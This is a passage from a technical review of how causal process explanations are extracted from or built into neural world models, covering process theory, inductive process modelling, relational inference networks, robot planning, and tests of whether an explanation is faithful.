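The rule of thumb lets the account pass through a feedback loop. Engineers need this to diagnose circuits, but economists such as Simon generally don't. Coiera reports that the two methods give the same order for systems without feedback. Both methods require knowledge from outside the equations. Forbus objected to the second method on the grounds that changes can also spread backwards through an equation, as in his example of heat changing the amount of stuff.

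Forbus criticised causal ordering because a variable that is exogenous in a small system may not be exogenous in a larger one that contains it. His own solution was to write the causal direction into the vocabulary, so that it is the same in every situation. Coiera replies that the objection applies better to Forbus. Causal ordering can be run again with different exogenous variables, whereas a direction written into the vocabulary stays fixed. This matters for the controller that holds B at a chosen pressure, although Forbus could answer that, minute by minute, the controller still changes the pressure by changing the amount.

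Kuipers concluded more generally from cases like this one that causal direction depends on the time scale. On a short time scale, water enters B, then the level rises, then the pressure rises. On a scale of hours, these changes happen together, and only a symmetrical relation remains. If a network is trained on one frame a minute, its data don't include the faster sequence.

The qualitative process compiler, a program that Coiera describes, translates models in Forbus's notation into QSIM constraints. Suppose that A raises C and B lowers it. In process theory, the two effects compete and the result is ambiguous. Written as two separate QSIM constraints, they contradict each other when A and B both rise, because one requires C to rise and the other requires it to fall. The compiler avoids this contradiction by assuming that A and B are the only influences on C and adding them up, but the resulting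 equation loses the direction of the influences. Extraction from a network has to reverse this translation, so it must restore both the direction and the possibility of other influences.

Interventions can supply the causal direction without a prior theory. Pouring more water into B increases both the amount of water and the pressure at the bottom. Then sealing the top and pumping in air raises the pressure again without changing the amount of water. So amount affects pressure, but pressure doesn't affect amount, at least when it is changed this way. Iwasaki and Simon's method can use the same evidence because it treats a variable as exogenous if an experimenter can manipulate it.

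It makes a difference whether the researcher intervenes on the water or on the network. Suppose a network receives both the amounts and the pressures as inputs. Changing only the pressure in its input shows whether its predictions depend on that input, which is a fact about the network. The network may well rely on the pressure for its prediction of the next amount, or it may ignore the pressure and use the amount, since the two agreed in every training example. Neither result shows which one determines the other in a real container. (Some networks have a causal graph built in, which settles what the network uses but not whether the graph is right.)

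### Starting from a list of processes

The methods described so far try to assemble processes from signs, thresholds and constraints. Inductive process modelling instead starts with a library of generic processes supplied by the researcher. The program then finds which of them, acting on which quantities and how strongly, reproduce the measurements. Bridewell (2010), in *Two Kinds of Knowledge in Scientific Discovery*, names qualitative process theory as one source of this idea.

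Langley and Arvay (2015), in *Heuristic Induction of Rate-Based Process Models*, present RPM, a program whose notation is very close to Forbus's. Each process has one rate, determined by a simple formula, and changes each of its quantities in proportion to that rate. They point out that the formula corresponds to Forbus's indirect influences, and each proportional change to a direct influence.

1. Apply each generic process to every suitable combination of quantities.
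2. Estimate the rate of change of each quantity from successive measurements.
3. Compute the rate of each candidate process at every moment.
4. For one quantity, look for a single process whose rate predicts the observed change. If none fits well enough, try pairs, then triples.
5. Carry the chosen processes over to the other quantities they affect, and repeat.

For the containers, a candidate flow has the rate $h_A - h_B$ while A is fuller. Fitting the change in A gives a factor of −0.5. Because a flow affects both its source and its destination, step 5 then requires the same process in the equation for B, where the fit gives +0.5. The library entry would state that the source must lose and the destination must gain, so RPM would reject a version with the signs reversed. RPM hardly has to determine whether there is one flow or two mechanisms, because a process that acts on both containers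 was in the library from the start.

Langley and Arvay tested RPM on 26 published measurements of two microscopic species, one of which (*Nasutum*) eats the other (*Aurelia*). The library contained predation and exponential growth or loss. With $N$ for the predator and $A$ for the prey, RPM found

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = 0.75A - 0.011NA, \qquad \frac{dN}{dt} = 0.0024NA - 0.57N.$$

The prey multiply, the predators die off, and predation removes prey and adds predators. The term $NA$ appears in both equations because it is the rate of one process, predation. Predation removes about 4.6 prey for each predator it adds, and this ratio is constant. The equations accounted for 84% of the variation in the prey's rate of change and 71% in the predator's. In a simulation, they reproduced the peaks and troughs of both populations, slightly shifted in time.

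Earlier programs, including the one in Bridewell, Langley and colleagues (2008), *Inductive Process Modeling*, had also done reasonably well on these measurements, but they needed much more computing time. They generated thousands of complete models and simulated each one repeatedly to adjust its constants. These simulations took up 99.99% of the computing time in most runs. RPM can avoid them only because it assumes that every relevant quantity has been measured and that rate formulas contain no unknown constants. The second assumption would exclude the raised pipe unless its height was already in the library. Langley, George and colleagues (2003), in *Robust Induction of Process Models from Time-Series Data*, had worked on both problems with a slower method that could handle unobserved quantities and find numerical conditions for processes. They used it to explain and predict measurements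 from batteries on the International Space Station.

As with Forbus's leaking tank, the method depends on a complete list of processes. If the library has no leak process, the program will either fail or attribute the loss to another process in the library. Langley and Arvay's *Flexible Model Induction through Heuristic Process Discovery* reduces this problem with a program that builds new generic processes when the existing ones can't produce an acceptable model. The program builds them by combining rate formulas with general ideas such as predation, so someone still has to supply those ideas.

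All these learners start from recorded or simulated behaviour, which a trained network could provide. For RPM, the network's predicted rates would replace the estimates in step 2. The result would describe the function the network computes, not the steps by which it computes it. For example, RPM would recover the same flow from A to B, with factors of −0.5 and +0.5, from both the network that stores only the sum and difference of the levels and the network that passes a separate message along the pipe.

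## Models built to state the causes they use

Inductive process modelling gives readable results because every model it considers is already a list of processes. Some designers of neural networks similarly make a network compute its predictions through a graph, a set of processes or a short program that people can inspect, so that nobody has to extract an explanation after training. Such a model is supposed to be interpretable by construction, and its explicit part is faithful to the model's computation as long as the predictions depend on it. That part still may not match the physical system's real mechanisms. Most of these models also contain ordinary neural networks, which are as hard to interpret as any other.

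### Which objects act on each other?

If hidden pipes join some of five containers, a recording of the liquid level in each should usually be enough to work out which containers are connected. *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems* (Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues, 2018) describes a network designed for problems of this kind.

1. The input is the recorded motion of every object, for instance its position and velocity at each moment.
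2. An encoder compares all pairs of objects and gives each pair a probability for each of several edge types. It passes messages between the objects twice. After the first pass, the result for a pair depends on those two objects alone. The second pass brings in the rest of the system, which helps the encoder to tell a direct connection between A and C from one that runs through B.
3. The network draws one edge type for each pair.
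4. A decoder predicts the next state. It is a graph network with a separate message network for each edge type.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big],$$

where $x$ is the recorded motion, $z$ is the set of edge types, and $q$ gives the encoder's probabilities for them. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalises edge probabilities that stray from a starting assumption $p(z)$, such as that most pairs don't interact.

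The modeller supplies the objects and the number of edge types, and can reserve one type for "no interaction", but does not label the edges. The modeller can then read out a graph that shows which objects interact and which interactions are of the same type.

However, the decoder may not use the graph. An object's velocity hardly changes over one short time step, so a decoder that assumes constant velocity predicts almost as well as one that uses the edges. The model would then produce an explicit graph whose edges mean nothing. To address this, Kipf and colleagues made the decoder predict ten steps ahead from its own outputs, so that the errors from ignoring the edges build up. Giving each edge type its own network also makes the edges harder to ignore.

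"Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems" reports that its network recovered the true interactions with high accuracy in simulations, including simulations of particles joined by invisible springs. On tracking data from basketball games, the network needed only a few edge types to predict the players' movements many steps ahead. But a basketball game has no true graph to compare with, so the evidence for those edges is that they help prediction.

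The graph shows which objects act on which, but not how. A neural network still computes the messages for "type 2", although symbolic regression could perhaps turn them into a formula, as it did with the graph networks distilled into force laws. *Factorised Neural Relational Inference for Multi-Interaction Systems* (2019) argues that an explicit graph is more valuable than very accurate trajectories for a machine meant to help with scientific investigation. That seems right if the graph is correct.

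*Roto-translated Local Coordinate Frames For Interacting Dynamical Systems* (2021) notes another limitation of the original method, which is that it assigns one graph to the whole recording. This suits objects joined by permanent springs, but not a pipe whose valve opens halfway through. The same paper describes a version in which the edges can change from step to step.

*Causal Discovery in Physical Systems from Videos* (2020) introduced V-CDN, which starts from raw video instead of known positions. One module learns, without labels, to track a set of points in the image. A second uses their movements to infer a graph of which points act on which, along with hidden properties of each connection, such as a spring's stiffness. A third uses the graph to predict where the points will go. In the model, every effect takes at least one time step, so the graph can include feedback.

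The survey *D'ya like DAGs?* (2021) classes V-CDN as a Granger-causal method. One variable Granger-causes another if its past improves the prediction of the other's future. This is weaker than ordinary causation. If a hidden pump fills tank A and, a second later, tank B, the level in A predicts the level in B and would count as a cause of it, even though no water passes between the tanks.

### Edges that last only as long as an interaction

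A fixed graph fits billiards badly. Any two balls might collide, so the graph needs an edge between every pair, even though at most moments no balls are touching. *Causal Process Models* (Orujlu, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a graph also misleads about interventions. If someone lifts a ball just before it hits another, the edges for the collision stay in the graph. The paper's model instead sets its edges anew at every step, so they can appear and disappear like the influences in Forbus's theory.

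1. A vision network divides the image into objects and describes each by a vector. Another network turns the agent's action, such as moving a block, into a force vector.
2. One controller selects pairs of objects that are interacting at this moment, and each pair shares a force.
3. A second controller determines whether the force affects one of the two objects or both.
4. Two further networks, shared by all objects and forces, compute each force from its pair of objects and update each object from the forces that reach it.

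An edge is either present or absent, so the controllers are hard to train by the usual method of small adjustments. Orujlu and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, rewarding the controllers for choosing edges that reduce the prediction error.

They also divide each object's vector into eight parts, one for each combination of whether the part affects other objects, whether the controllers use it, and whether it can change. A ball's mass should end up in a part that affects other objects but can't change. A colour that varies with the lighting should end up in a part that can change but doesn't affect other objects. The designers fix what each part can do, and training determines what goes into it.

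Another built-in assumption is that each force joins exactly two objects and can affect only those two. The software also requires interactions to spread outwards from the object that the action moved, and it puts a penalty on each edge.

Orujlu and colleagues tested the model in a simulated world of coloured blocks, where the only force is pushing and a block can push only lighter ones. They trained it to predict one step ahead, then measured how often its prediction after ten steps was closer to the true state than to any other. It broadly outperformed ten other models, and its lead grew with the number of steps.

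Although the model predicted better than its competitors, its graph was much less impressive. With three blocks, it found only about 40% of the interactions that took place. On steps with an interaction, 85% of the edges it drew correctly pointed from a heavier block to a lighter one. The rule that effects spread from the block that was moved probably helped this score, because that block does the pushing. The model also drew edges on steps when no blocks were interacting.

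The researchers then removed one component at a time. Choosing edges at random lowered the ten-step score by 8.45 percentage points, and merging the eight parts of the vectors lowered it by 13.01. They warn that the first figure may be too low because three blocks give only three pairs to choose from. Each figure also rests on two training runs. Still, much of the benefit seems to come from the divided vectors rather than the graph.

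The labels on those parts can't be relied on either. Linear probes recovered a block's position almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.99) from every part that can change, and hardly at all from the others. Orujlu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model stores position in the right place. But a part that never changes is poorly suited to storing the position of a moving block, so the design nearly guarantees this result. Position was just as readable from the part reserved for properties that affect nothing and that the controllers ignore, which is more revealing because a block's position matters a great deal in an environment based on pushing.

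We also can't read the conditions for an edge directly from the model. We can see that an edge was present at step 12, but not that the blocks had to be touching. The controller computes the probability of an edge from two learned vectors, and extracting the condition from that calculation would take the same work as extracting it from any other network.

### Processes that take time

*ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a robot planning system that represents conditions explicitly. A robot that puts a jug of water on a burner can do something else while the water heats, provided that its world model includes heating as a process that continues without the robot. The table compares the form of these processes with Forbus's, using boiling as an example.

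| Part of the process | Boiling a jug of water | Counterpart in Forbus's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | A jug and a burner | Individuals |
| Condition at the start | The jug has water in it and stands on the burner, which is on | Preconditions and quantity conditions |
| Condition throughout | The jug stays there and the burner stays on | The same conditions, which must keep holding |
| Effect | "The water is boiling" becomes true | Influences on quantities |
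| Delay | A probability distribution over waiting times | None |
| Strength | How likely the effect is | None |

The main difference is that Forbus's processes change the rate at which a quantity rises or falls, while these make a yes-or-no fact true after a delay. The model can leave out the water's temperature and represent heating only as a delay. Because that delay belongs to the process and doesn't depend on the state of the jug, the model can't express that a half-full jug boils sooner than a full one. This hardly matters for planning a meal, but it leaves out part of an explanation of boiling.

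The robot starts with skills such as picking up and placing objects, a description of what those skills do, a few basic facts to track, and one or two demonstrations. It learns the rest in a loop.

1. A large language model proposes more facts to track. Each is a short Python program that can put a question about the camera image to a vision-language model.
2. The system cuts its recordings wherever a fact changes and groups the pieces by what changed.
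3. For each group, the language model suggests a few possible processes. The system fits a delay and a strength to each and keeps the one that best combines a good fit with a short description.
4. The robot plans with the resulting model, acts, and adds what happened to its recordings.

Liang and colleagues ran this in five simulated tabletop environments and tested it on 50 new tasks in each, with more objects and harder goals than in training. The robot learned one to four processes per environment within three rounds of practice. It then solved nearly all the tasks that involved making coffee, toppling dominoes or blowing a ball through a maze with fans, and over 80% of those that involved boiling water or growing plants. A reinforcement learning method did poorly even with a thousand times as much practice. Planning directly with a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did poorly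 except on easy tasks such as coffee, though a current model might do better.

The robot also did as well as a hand-written set of processes in two environments and better in two others, which Liang and colleagues attribute to its fitted delays. When they gave every hand-written process the same delay, the hand-written set solved almost no tasks, so these plans depend on the timing of the processes.

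In the boiling environment, water spills if the tap runs with no jug beneath it, or if the jug is already full. The robot learned only the first condition, apparently because the method learns one process for each kind of change and requires all of that process's conditions to hold at once. It therefore can't represent an effect with two alternative causes. The cause it missed, a full jug, is also a limit point in Forbus's sense, the level at which water reaches the rim.

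It is hard to say how much of this is discovery, because the language model, which replaces the library used in inductive process modelling, was trained on a lot of text about burners and water. Without its suggestions, the number of possible conditions for one process reached $2^{50}$. The best evidence that the system learns from experience is that the robot found by trial and error that the plants grow only when the watering jug is the same colour as the pot, which nobody could learn from reading about gardening. The yes-or-no facts still depend on a neural network that processes an image, and if it misjudges whether a jug is full, the written process doesn't show why.

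### Explanations as programs

The Neural Theorizer, from Baek, Lee and colleagues' *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026), is also designed to produce an explanation, but its explanation is a program made of operations that it learns. It takes a pair of observations, before and after, and has a codebook with a fixed number of codes, which mean nothing at first. One network picks a code based on the current state and the final observation, and a second network changes the state according to that code. They repeat this until the state matches the final observation.

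The levels in the two containers might start at 80 and 20 and end at 69.2 and 30.8. The program could be "code 7, code 7", where code 7 has come to stand for one step of flow. Running this program on levels of 60 and 20 should give 52.8 and 27.2. Baek and colleagues test for this kind of transfer because a code could otherwise simply store the answer.

Training favours short programs that reproduce the outcome, and requires every intermediate state to be one that could be observed. In one experiment, an object moved up, down, left or right on a grid. The training data contained a third of the possible sequences of one to three moves, and some moves never appeared on their own. The baselines represent the whole change with a single code or vector. The table gives average scores, where 1 is perfect.

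| Model | Reproducing a familiar change | Transferring it | Transferring a new combination | Transferring a longer sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single code | 0.988 | 0.983 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Single vector | 0.975 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Neural Theorizer | 0.914 | 0.911 | 0.933 | 0.845 |
| Neural Theorizer with search | 0.993 | 0.970 | 0.976 | 0.907 |

The program loses some accuracy on familiar changes, though the version that samples 64 programs and takes a vote recovers it. The program also handles combinations on which the baselines fail completely. The single vector in the second row shows that a model can reproduce what it has seen almost perfectly while encoding only the particular outcome.

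Arithmetic was harder, with multiplications by 2, 3, 5 or 7 as the hidden operations. On sequences of four to six operations, the Neural Theorizer scored at most 0.038 without search. With a search over 1,024 programs, it reached 0.707 when training had covered all the shorter sequences.

The codes match the real operations only under some settings. With a moderate preference for short programs, the codes matched all the true moves on the grid. With a stronger preference, the match fell to 0.213 because the network shortened its programs by assigning one code to several moves at once. Baek and colleagues could check the match because they had written the moves themselves. They acknowledge that in general the codes need not correspond to human concepts or true causes.

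The program is also incomplete as a causal explanation. The network needs the outcome to write the program, so the program describes what kind of change took place but not why water flowed instead of standing still. What code 7 does to the levels is also still hidden in the second network's weights.

### Formulas and rules that can be wrong

*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) presents COMET, which produces ordinary formulas with no neural components. COMET works on old Atari games and has access to the emulator's memory.

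1. Record a game, with the image, the contents of the memory and the player's action at each step.
2. Detect the objects in each image, and use symbolic regression to find which memory cell determines each of their properties. The height of the ball, for instance, might be the value of one cell minus 14.
3. Search for a formula that gives the next value of that cell, and for the condition under which it is updated. The formula may contain a new cell, such as one that is added to the height at every step.
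4. Repeat step 3 for each new cell until no more appear.
5. Ask a language model to name the cells. It correctly named the one added to the ball's height as the ball's vertical velocity.

Dillies and colleagues recorded one game of Pong and one of Freeway, each about 8,000 steps long. They checked the resulting formulas against published descriptions of the games' memory, and also changed memory cells to see what happened on the screen. Most of the formulas were right, including the conditions for two cars in Freeway, one of which moves only every third frame and the other only every fourth.

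COMET sometimes identifies the wrong cause. In Pong, the computer's paddle moves towards the height of the ball, but COMET found that it moves with the ball's vertical speed, a simpler rule that nearly always fits. The rule fails when the ball is above the paddle and falling, because it predicts that the paddle will move down when it actually moves up. COMET was meant to avoid such confusions, which also affect neural networks trained to play Pong. These networks often track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and play badly once that paddle is hidden. In Freeway, COMET's formula for some cars includes a cell that records whether the game is over, only because that cell happened to hold −1 throughout the game.

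An emulator is about the easiest system to extract an explanation from, because it keeps each quantity in its own cell. Joseph and colleagues did not find such compact variables in video encoders. Yet COMET still treated correlation as causation. So even if a neural network had such variables, recording them while it runs would not alone establish which ones drive which. Dillies and colleagues say that interventions would correct both errors, and they plan to automate those interventions.

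Rules can replace formulas when the states are facts instead of numbers. *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes logical rules while it plays. Before each step, the agent predicts what will change. If something changes unexpectedly, it uses templates to add rules that would have predicted the change. If a predicted change doesn't happen, it deletes the rules responsible. When the available concepts are not enough, it invents a new one, which is called predicate invention. In a game where the agent has to cross a grid without stepping into lava, it invented a concept that amounts to "moving" and used it in both the rule for changing position and the rule for dying.

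After 23 steps the agent had 43 rules and definitions, and it reached the goal in its second game. PPO, a standard method that trains a neural network by trial and error, first succeeded in game 129. The rules also worked unchanged on a larger grid. The comparison favors the agent, because it received the state as a list of facts, along with hand-chosen concepts, their types and the templates. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues admit that one would expect a logical learner to win on a grid. The 43 rules are also only those that nothing has yet contradicted, so, as in Pong, a rule based on a coincidence would survive until the coincidence stopped holding.

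These two systems are the most readable, but they need the most preparation because someone has to supply the memory cells or the facts.

### Adding structure to a video model

Another option is to attach a structured part to a large video model without changing the model itself. *Abductive World Modeling via Causal Representation Learning* (2026), from the company Baize Tongjing, does this with V-JEPA 2. Added networks take the video model's encoding of a clip and its prediction of what comes next, and compute a state for each object, then a state for how each object is changing, and finally a state for each pair of objects. Unlike the graphs of Kipf and colleagues, these states are learned partly from annotations of objects, motion and interactions.

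CLEVRER is the main test of causal questions. It pairs simulated clips of colliding objects with questions about what happened, why it happened, what will happen next, and what would have happened if one object had been missing. Adding the structured states raised the share of questions answered correctly from 42.2% to 49.3%. The paper reports this relative gain as a 16.8% improvement in causal reasoning. Each question has two options, so judging each option at random would give about 25%.

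The evaluation used only the questions about what happens next, which a model can answer by forecasting well. It didn't include the "why" and "what if" questions, for which a causal account would matter most. The comparison also favours the new model, because it had extra annotations that plain V-JEPA 2 lacked. Some or all of the gain may come from those annotations.

The pair states also do not indicate a direction. The network builds each one from sums and absolute differences, which are the same whichever object comes first, so it can represent that two objects collide but not that one pushes the other. When the researchers removed the state of a pair in contact, the score for detecting contact fell from 0.963 to 0.949, where 0.5 is chance. Removing an unrelated pair lowered it to 0.952, so the prediction depends only slightly more on the relevant pair than on an irrelevant one. Removing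 objects gave a clearer result, with accuracy on the questions falling from 50.2% to 43.5% without the relevant object and to 47.3% without an unrelated one.

Nearly all the evidence about these models comes from simulations with a handful of clearly separated objects. *MECD* (2024) likewise says that CLEVRER and V-CDN were never extended to general video. The structured version of V-JEPA 2 is an exception. It was also tested on real kitchen videos, where it was much better than the original at recognising actions (43.1% against 25.7%). But the labels for those videos are verbs and nouns, such as "cutting" and "onion", and nobody has annotated what caused what.

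## Measuring whether an extracted explanation is faithful

When a model computes its predictions through an explicit graph or formula, that graph or formula is faithful by design. An explanation extracted from an ordinary network after training may not be faithful, and comparing it with the physical system can't guarantee that it is.

Suppose that the flow $F$ between two containers is always 0.5 times the difference in their levels, $d$. A network learns from recordings in which the difference never exceeds 1.0, so the recorded flow never exceeds 0.5. The network reproduces these recordings perfectly, but it never predicts a flow above 0.5, even for larger differences. A researcher might extract from the network either a linear law, $F = 0.5d$, or a law with a ceiling, $F = \min(0.5d,\ 0.5)$.

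| Difference in levels | Flow of the water | Network's prediction | Linear law | Ceiling law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

At a difference of 2.0, only the linear law matches the water and only the ceiling law matches the network, so the ceiling law is faithful even though it is incorrect. Up to 1.0, both laws match the network and the water, so we can't tell from more data in that range which law describes the network.

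### Comparing outputs

The simplest test compares the explanation's predictions with the network's. For an input $x_i$, write $e(x_i)$ for the explanation's prediction, $g(x_i)$ for the network's prediction and $y_i$ for what the physical system does. Over $n$ inputs, there are two errors to compute:

$$E_{\text{network}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(e(x_i) - g(x_i)\big)^2, \qquad E_{\text{system}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(e(x_i) - y_i\big)^2.$$

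Only $E_{\text{network}}$ measures faithfulness. At a difference of 2.0, $E_{\text{network}}$ is 0.25 for the linear law and 0 for the ceiling law, while $E_{\text{system}}$ is 0 for the linear law and 0.25 for the ceiling law. Where a network is accurate, the two errors are nearly equal and easy to confuse, so the test also needs inputs from outside the training range. The linear law would pass if it were restricted to $d \le 1.0$.

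A researcher can also test agreement only near one input. SLIME, a method in Tan and colleagues' software, fits a formula to a network's outputs around a chosen point, using the nearest real examples and some artificial ones. They score the formula on other nearby points against the network's predictions rather than the true values, which is the right comparison for faithfulness. Around a difference of 0.6, SLIME should return $0.5d$, and around 2.0 it should return the constant 0.5. Both formulas are faithful where they were fitted, but neither shows that the network's behaviour changes at 1.0.

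An explanation can also match a model's outputs without matching its intermediate steps. For example, Newton's law fitted the force predictions of a nearest-neighbour model that contained no law. The inductive bias probe has the same limitation, because it examines only a network's outputs after further training.

### Putting the formula in the network

A stricter test replaces part of the network with the formula that is supposed to explain it and runs the rest as before. Suppose the container network passes a message along the pipe, and the ceiling is in that message. If we replace the message with $0.5d$, the network predicts a flow of 1.0 at a difference of 2.0, and its squared error against the real water falls from 0.25 to 0. Judged only by that error, the formula would seem an excellent account of the message, but it has corrected the message instead of describing it. We must therefore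 compare the modified network's output with the original network's output. The Lorenz formulas that outperformed their network on new trajectories raise the same problem.

Further training makes the test even weaker. Tan and colleagues' software can keep the formula fixed while the other weights adjust to it. This helps build a better predictor, but the other weights may compensate for a bad formula, so good predictions afterwards don't show that the formula matches the part it replaced.

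The test also needs a baseline, because a network may hardly use the part being tested. When Tan and colleagues replaced between one and seven layers of a language model with formulas, they compared the results with skipping those layers altogether, which hurt performance more. They had to compress the activations before fitting the formulas, and compression alone reduced accuracy nearly as much as compression and formulas together. Without this second comparison, they might have attributed the loss to the formulas.

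### Intervening on the network and on the water

An explanation that names internal variables should predict what happens when someone changes them. In the earlier example of the network with the message, a researcher can copy the message from a run with a difference of 2.0 into a run with a difference of 0.6. The linear law predicts that the flow will now be 1.0, the ceiling law predicts 0.5, and the network gives 0.5. This interchange test can tell the two laws apart, provided that some of the copied values come from outside the training range. The test does not check the researcher's prior decision about which activations stand for which variable.

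A physical intervention changes the containers, for example by closing the valve or pouring in water. The researcher works out what the explanation predicts, films the result, and gives the network the film up to just after the change. A match between the explanation's prediction and the network's forecast is evidence that the explanation is faithful. Comparing the prediction with the rest of the film tests whether the explanation is correct about the water. If the training films included closed valves and added water, however, a network that copies similar recordings could still match a pressure explanation every time.

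*Understanding the limits of latent world models* tests whether networks themselves get the effects of actions right. (It uses the word "faithful" for this, but its comparison is with the environment, so it measures correctness.) The test gives a world model a sequence of actions and lets it predict $H$ steps ahead without further observations. It then compares the predicted latent state $\hat z_H$ with the one that the encoder $\mathbf h$ computes from the observations $x$ and actions $a$ that really occurred:

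$$\text{LRC}(H) = R^2\big(\mathbf h(x_{\leq H}, a_{<H}),\ \hat z_H\big).$$

A perfect model scores 100% on latent rollout consistency (LRC) at every $H$. A latent state that has lost most of the information about the system may also be easy to predict, so the study uses probes alongside the score.

The study covers three well-known designs on simple simulated tasks, such as swinging up and balancing a pole attached to a cart. On that task, a version of TD-MPC2, one of these designs, earned a reward of 878 when it received the simulator's exact state, with a consistency of 83.4% after 30 steps. A version that received a single camera frame and the true velocities earned almost the same reward, 865, but its consistency was only 5.0%. With the same inputs, another design, LeWM, had a consistency of 94.4% but earned a reward of only 195. Success at a task is therefore poor evidence that a model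 predicts well. The study suggests that the parts of TD-MPC2 that choose and evaluate actions may make up for its bad predictions. If so, a faithful explanation of the predictor would describe the pole incorrectly and wouldn't explain the agent's success either.

### Training again, and keeping it short

Another test is to train the network several times from different random weights, extract an explanation each time and see whether the explanations agree. With $m$ runs, the average disagreement is

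$$D = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \big|e_i(x_k) - e_j(x_k)\big|.$$

Comparing predictions is safer than comparing the formulas as written, since the same law can look quite different in different coordinates.

This test can reject faithful explanations and accept unfaithful ones. Above a difference of 1.0, one container network might level off, another might keep rising and a third might bend back down, because the training data doesn't determine their outputs there. Faithful explanations of the three should disagree. But if the search program allows only subtraction and multiplication, it may return $0.5d$ for all of them, and they would agree only because of the search program. Extracting several times from one network, with different data and different permitted operations, helps separate variation caused by the search program from variation between networks.

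Complexity is the last thing people usually measure, often as a penalty on the number of nodes $c(e)$ in the formula:

$$\text{cost}(e) = E_{\text{network}}(e) + \lambda\, c(e).$$

A complete list of the network's weights would be perfectly faithful but explain nothing, so some penalty on complexity is necessary, though it biases the choice of law. The linear law has three nodes and the ceiling law has five. Their errors are equal on data from the training range, so the penalty selects the linear law, which in this case is correct about the physical system but unfaithful to the network. A preference for short laws makes sense if nature is simple, but there is much less reason to expect a trained network to be simple.

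There is an argument for sometimes preferring the less accurate account. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) take three conditions for representation from the philosophical literature. A part of a system represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can get the property wrong. Under the ceiling law, the network's message at a difference of 2.0 is correct. We can say that the network misrepresents the flow only if we attribute the linear law to it, although that law fits it less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that attributing the simpler computation might also lead to better predictions in general. It clearly wouldn't in the container example, because predicting what this network will do at 2.0 requires the ceiling.

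### One network, thousands of explanations

An explanation that passes all the internal tests may not be the only explanation of the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checked this with networks small enough to list almost all the possible explanations.

Their first network computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched it in two ways.

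Starting from the network, they looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections that give the right answers on their own. The measure is the circuit error,

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[S(x_i) = g(x_i)\big],$$

where $S$ is the circuit's answer, $g$ is the full network's, and the bracketed term counts 1 when the two agree. There were 85 circuits with an error of zero. For each, they then listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activations. On average there were about 536 ways for each circuit, or 45,543 in total.

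Starting from algorithms instead, they took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched for neurons that passed every interchange test for those gates. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. None of the trained networks had exactly one circuit reading.

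These totals exaggerate the difficulty for process explanations because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. If two researchers find the same formula for the flow between the containers in different groups of neurons, they disagree about the network's layout but agree about how the water moves. The two XOR algorithms can't be reconciled this way because they have different intermediate steps.

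XOR is also a simple function, with only four possible inputs apart from noise. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though beyond four gates the change was no longer statistically significant. A world model has to predict many quantities over a continuous range, which may rule out many more competing explanations. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

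Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that an explanation should be rejected in favor of a completely different one because it has one more node. They suggest that uniqueness may not be needed if the purpose is only to predict or control the network. Physicists, for example, use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and predict the same motions.

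### When the mapping does the work

The interchange tests need a mapping between the network's activations and the explanation's variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even for one network and one causal model, the mapping is not unique. The usual choice is a rotation of the activations, which assumes that the network stores each variable along straight lines. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that assumption. They proved that if any reversible mapping is allowed, any algorithm can get a perfect score on any network, under five conditions:

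- the possible inputs can be listed one by one;
- every input gives a different hidden state at every layer;
- at every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network and the algorithm both solve the task.

The second condition makes the trick possible. If no two inputs share a hidden state, a complex enough mapping can identify both inputs of a swap from their hidden states, like a huge lookup table. It can then convert the swapped values into whichever hidden state produces the answer that the algorithm requires. The mapping performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to turn the final state into an output. In principle, an account in which the water evaporates from A and rains into B could get a perfect score this way, as long as it arrived at the right water levels.

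They also showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. One experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The model has to complete the sentence with the recipient's name. A flexible mapping reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the ability appeared only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly from the start. The scores of linear mappings stayed much closer to the model's actual ability.

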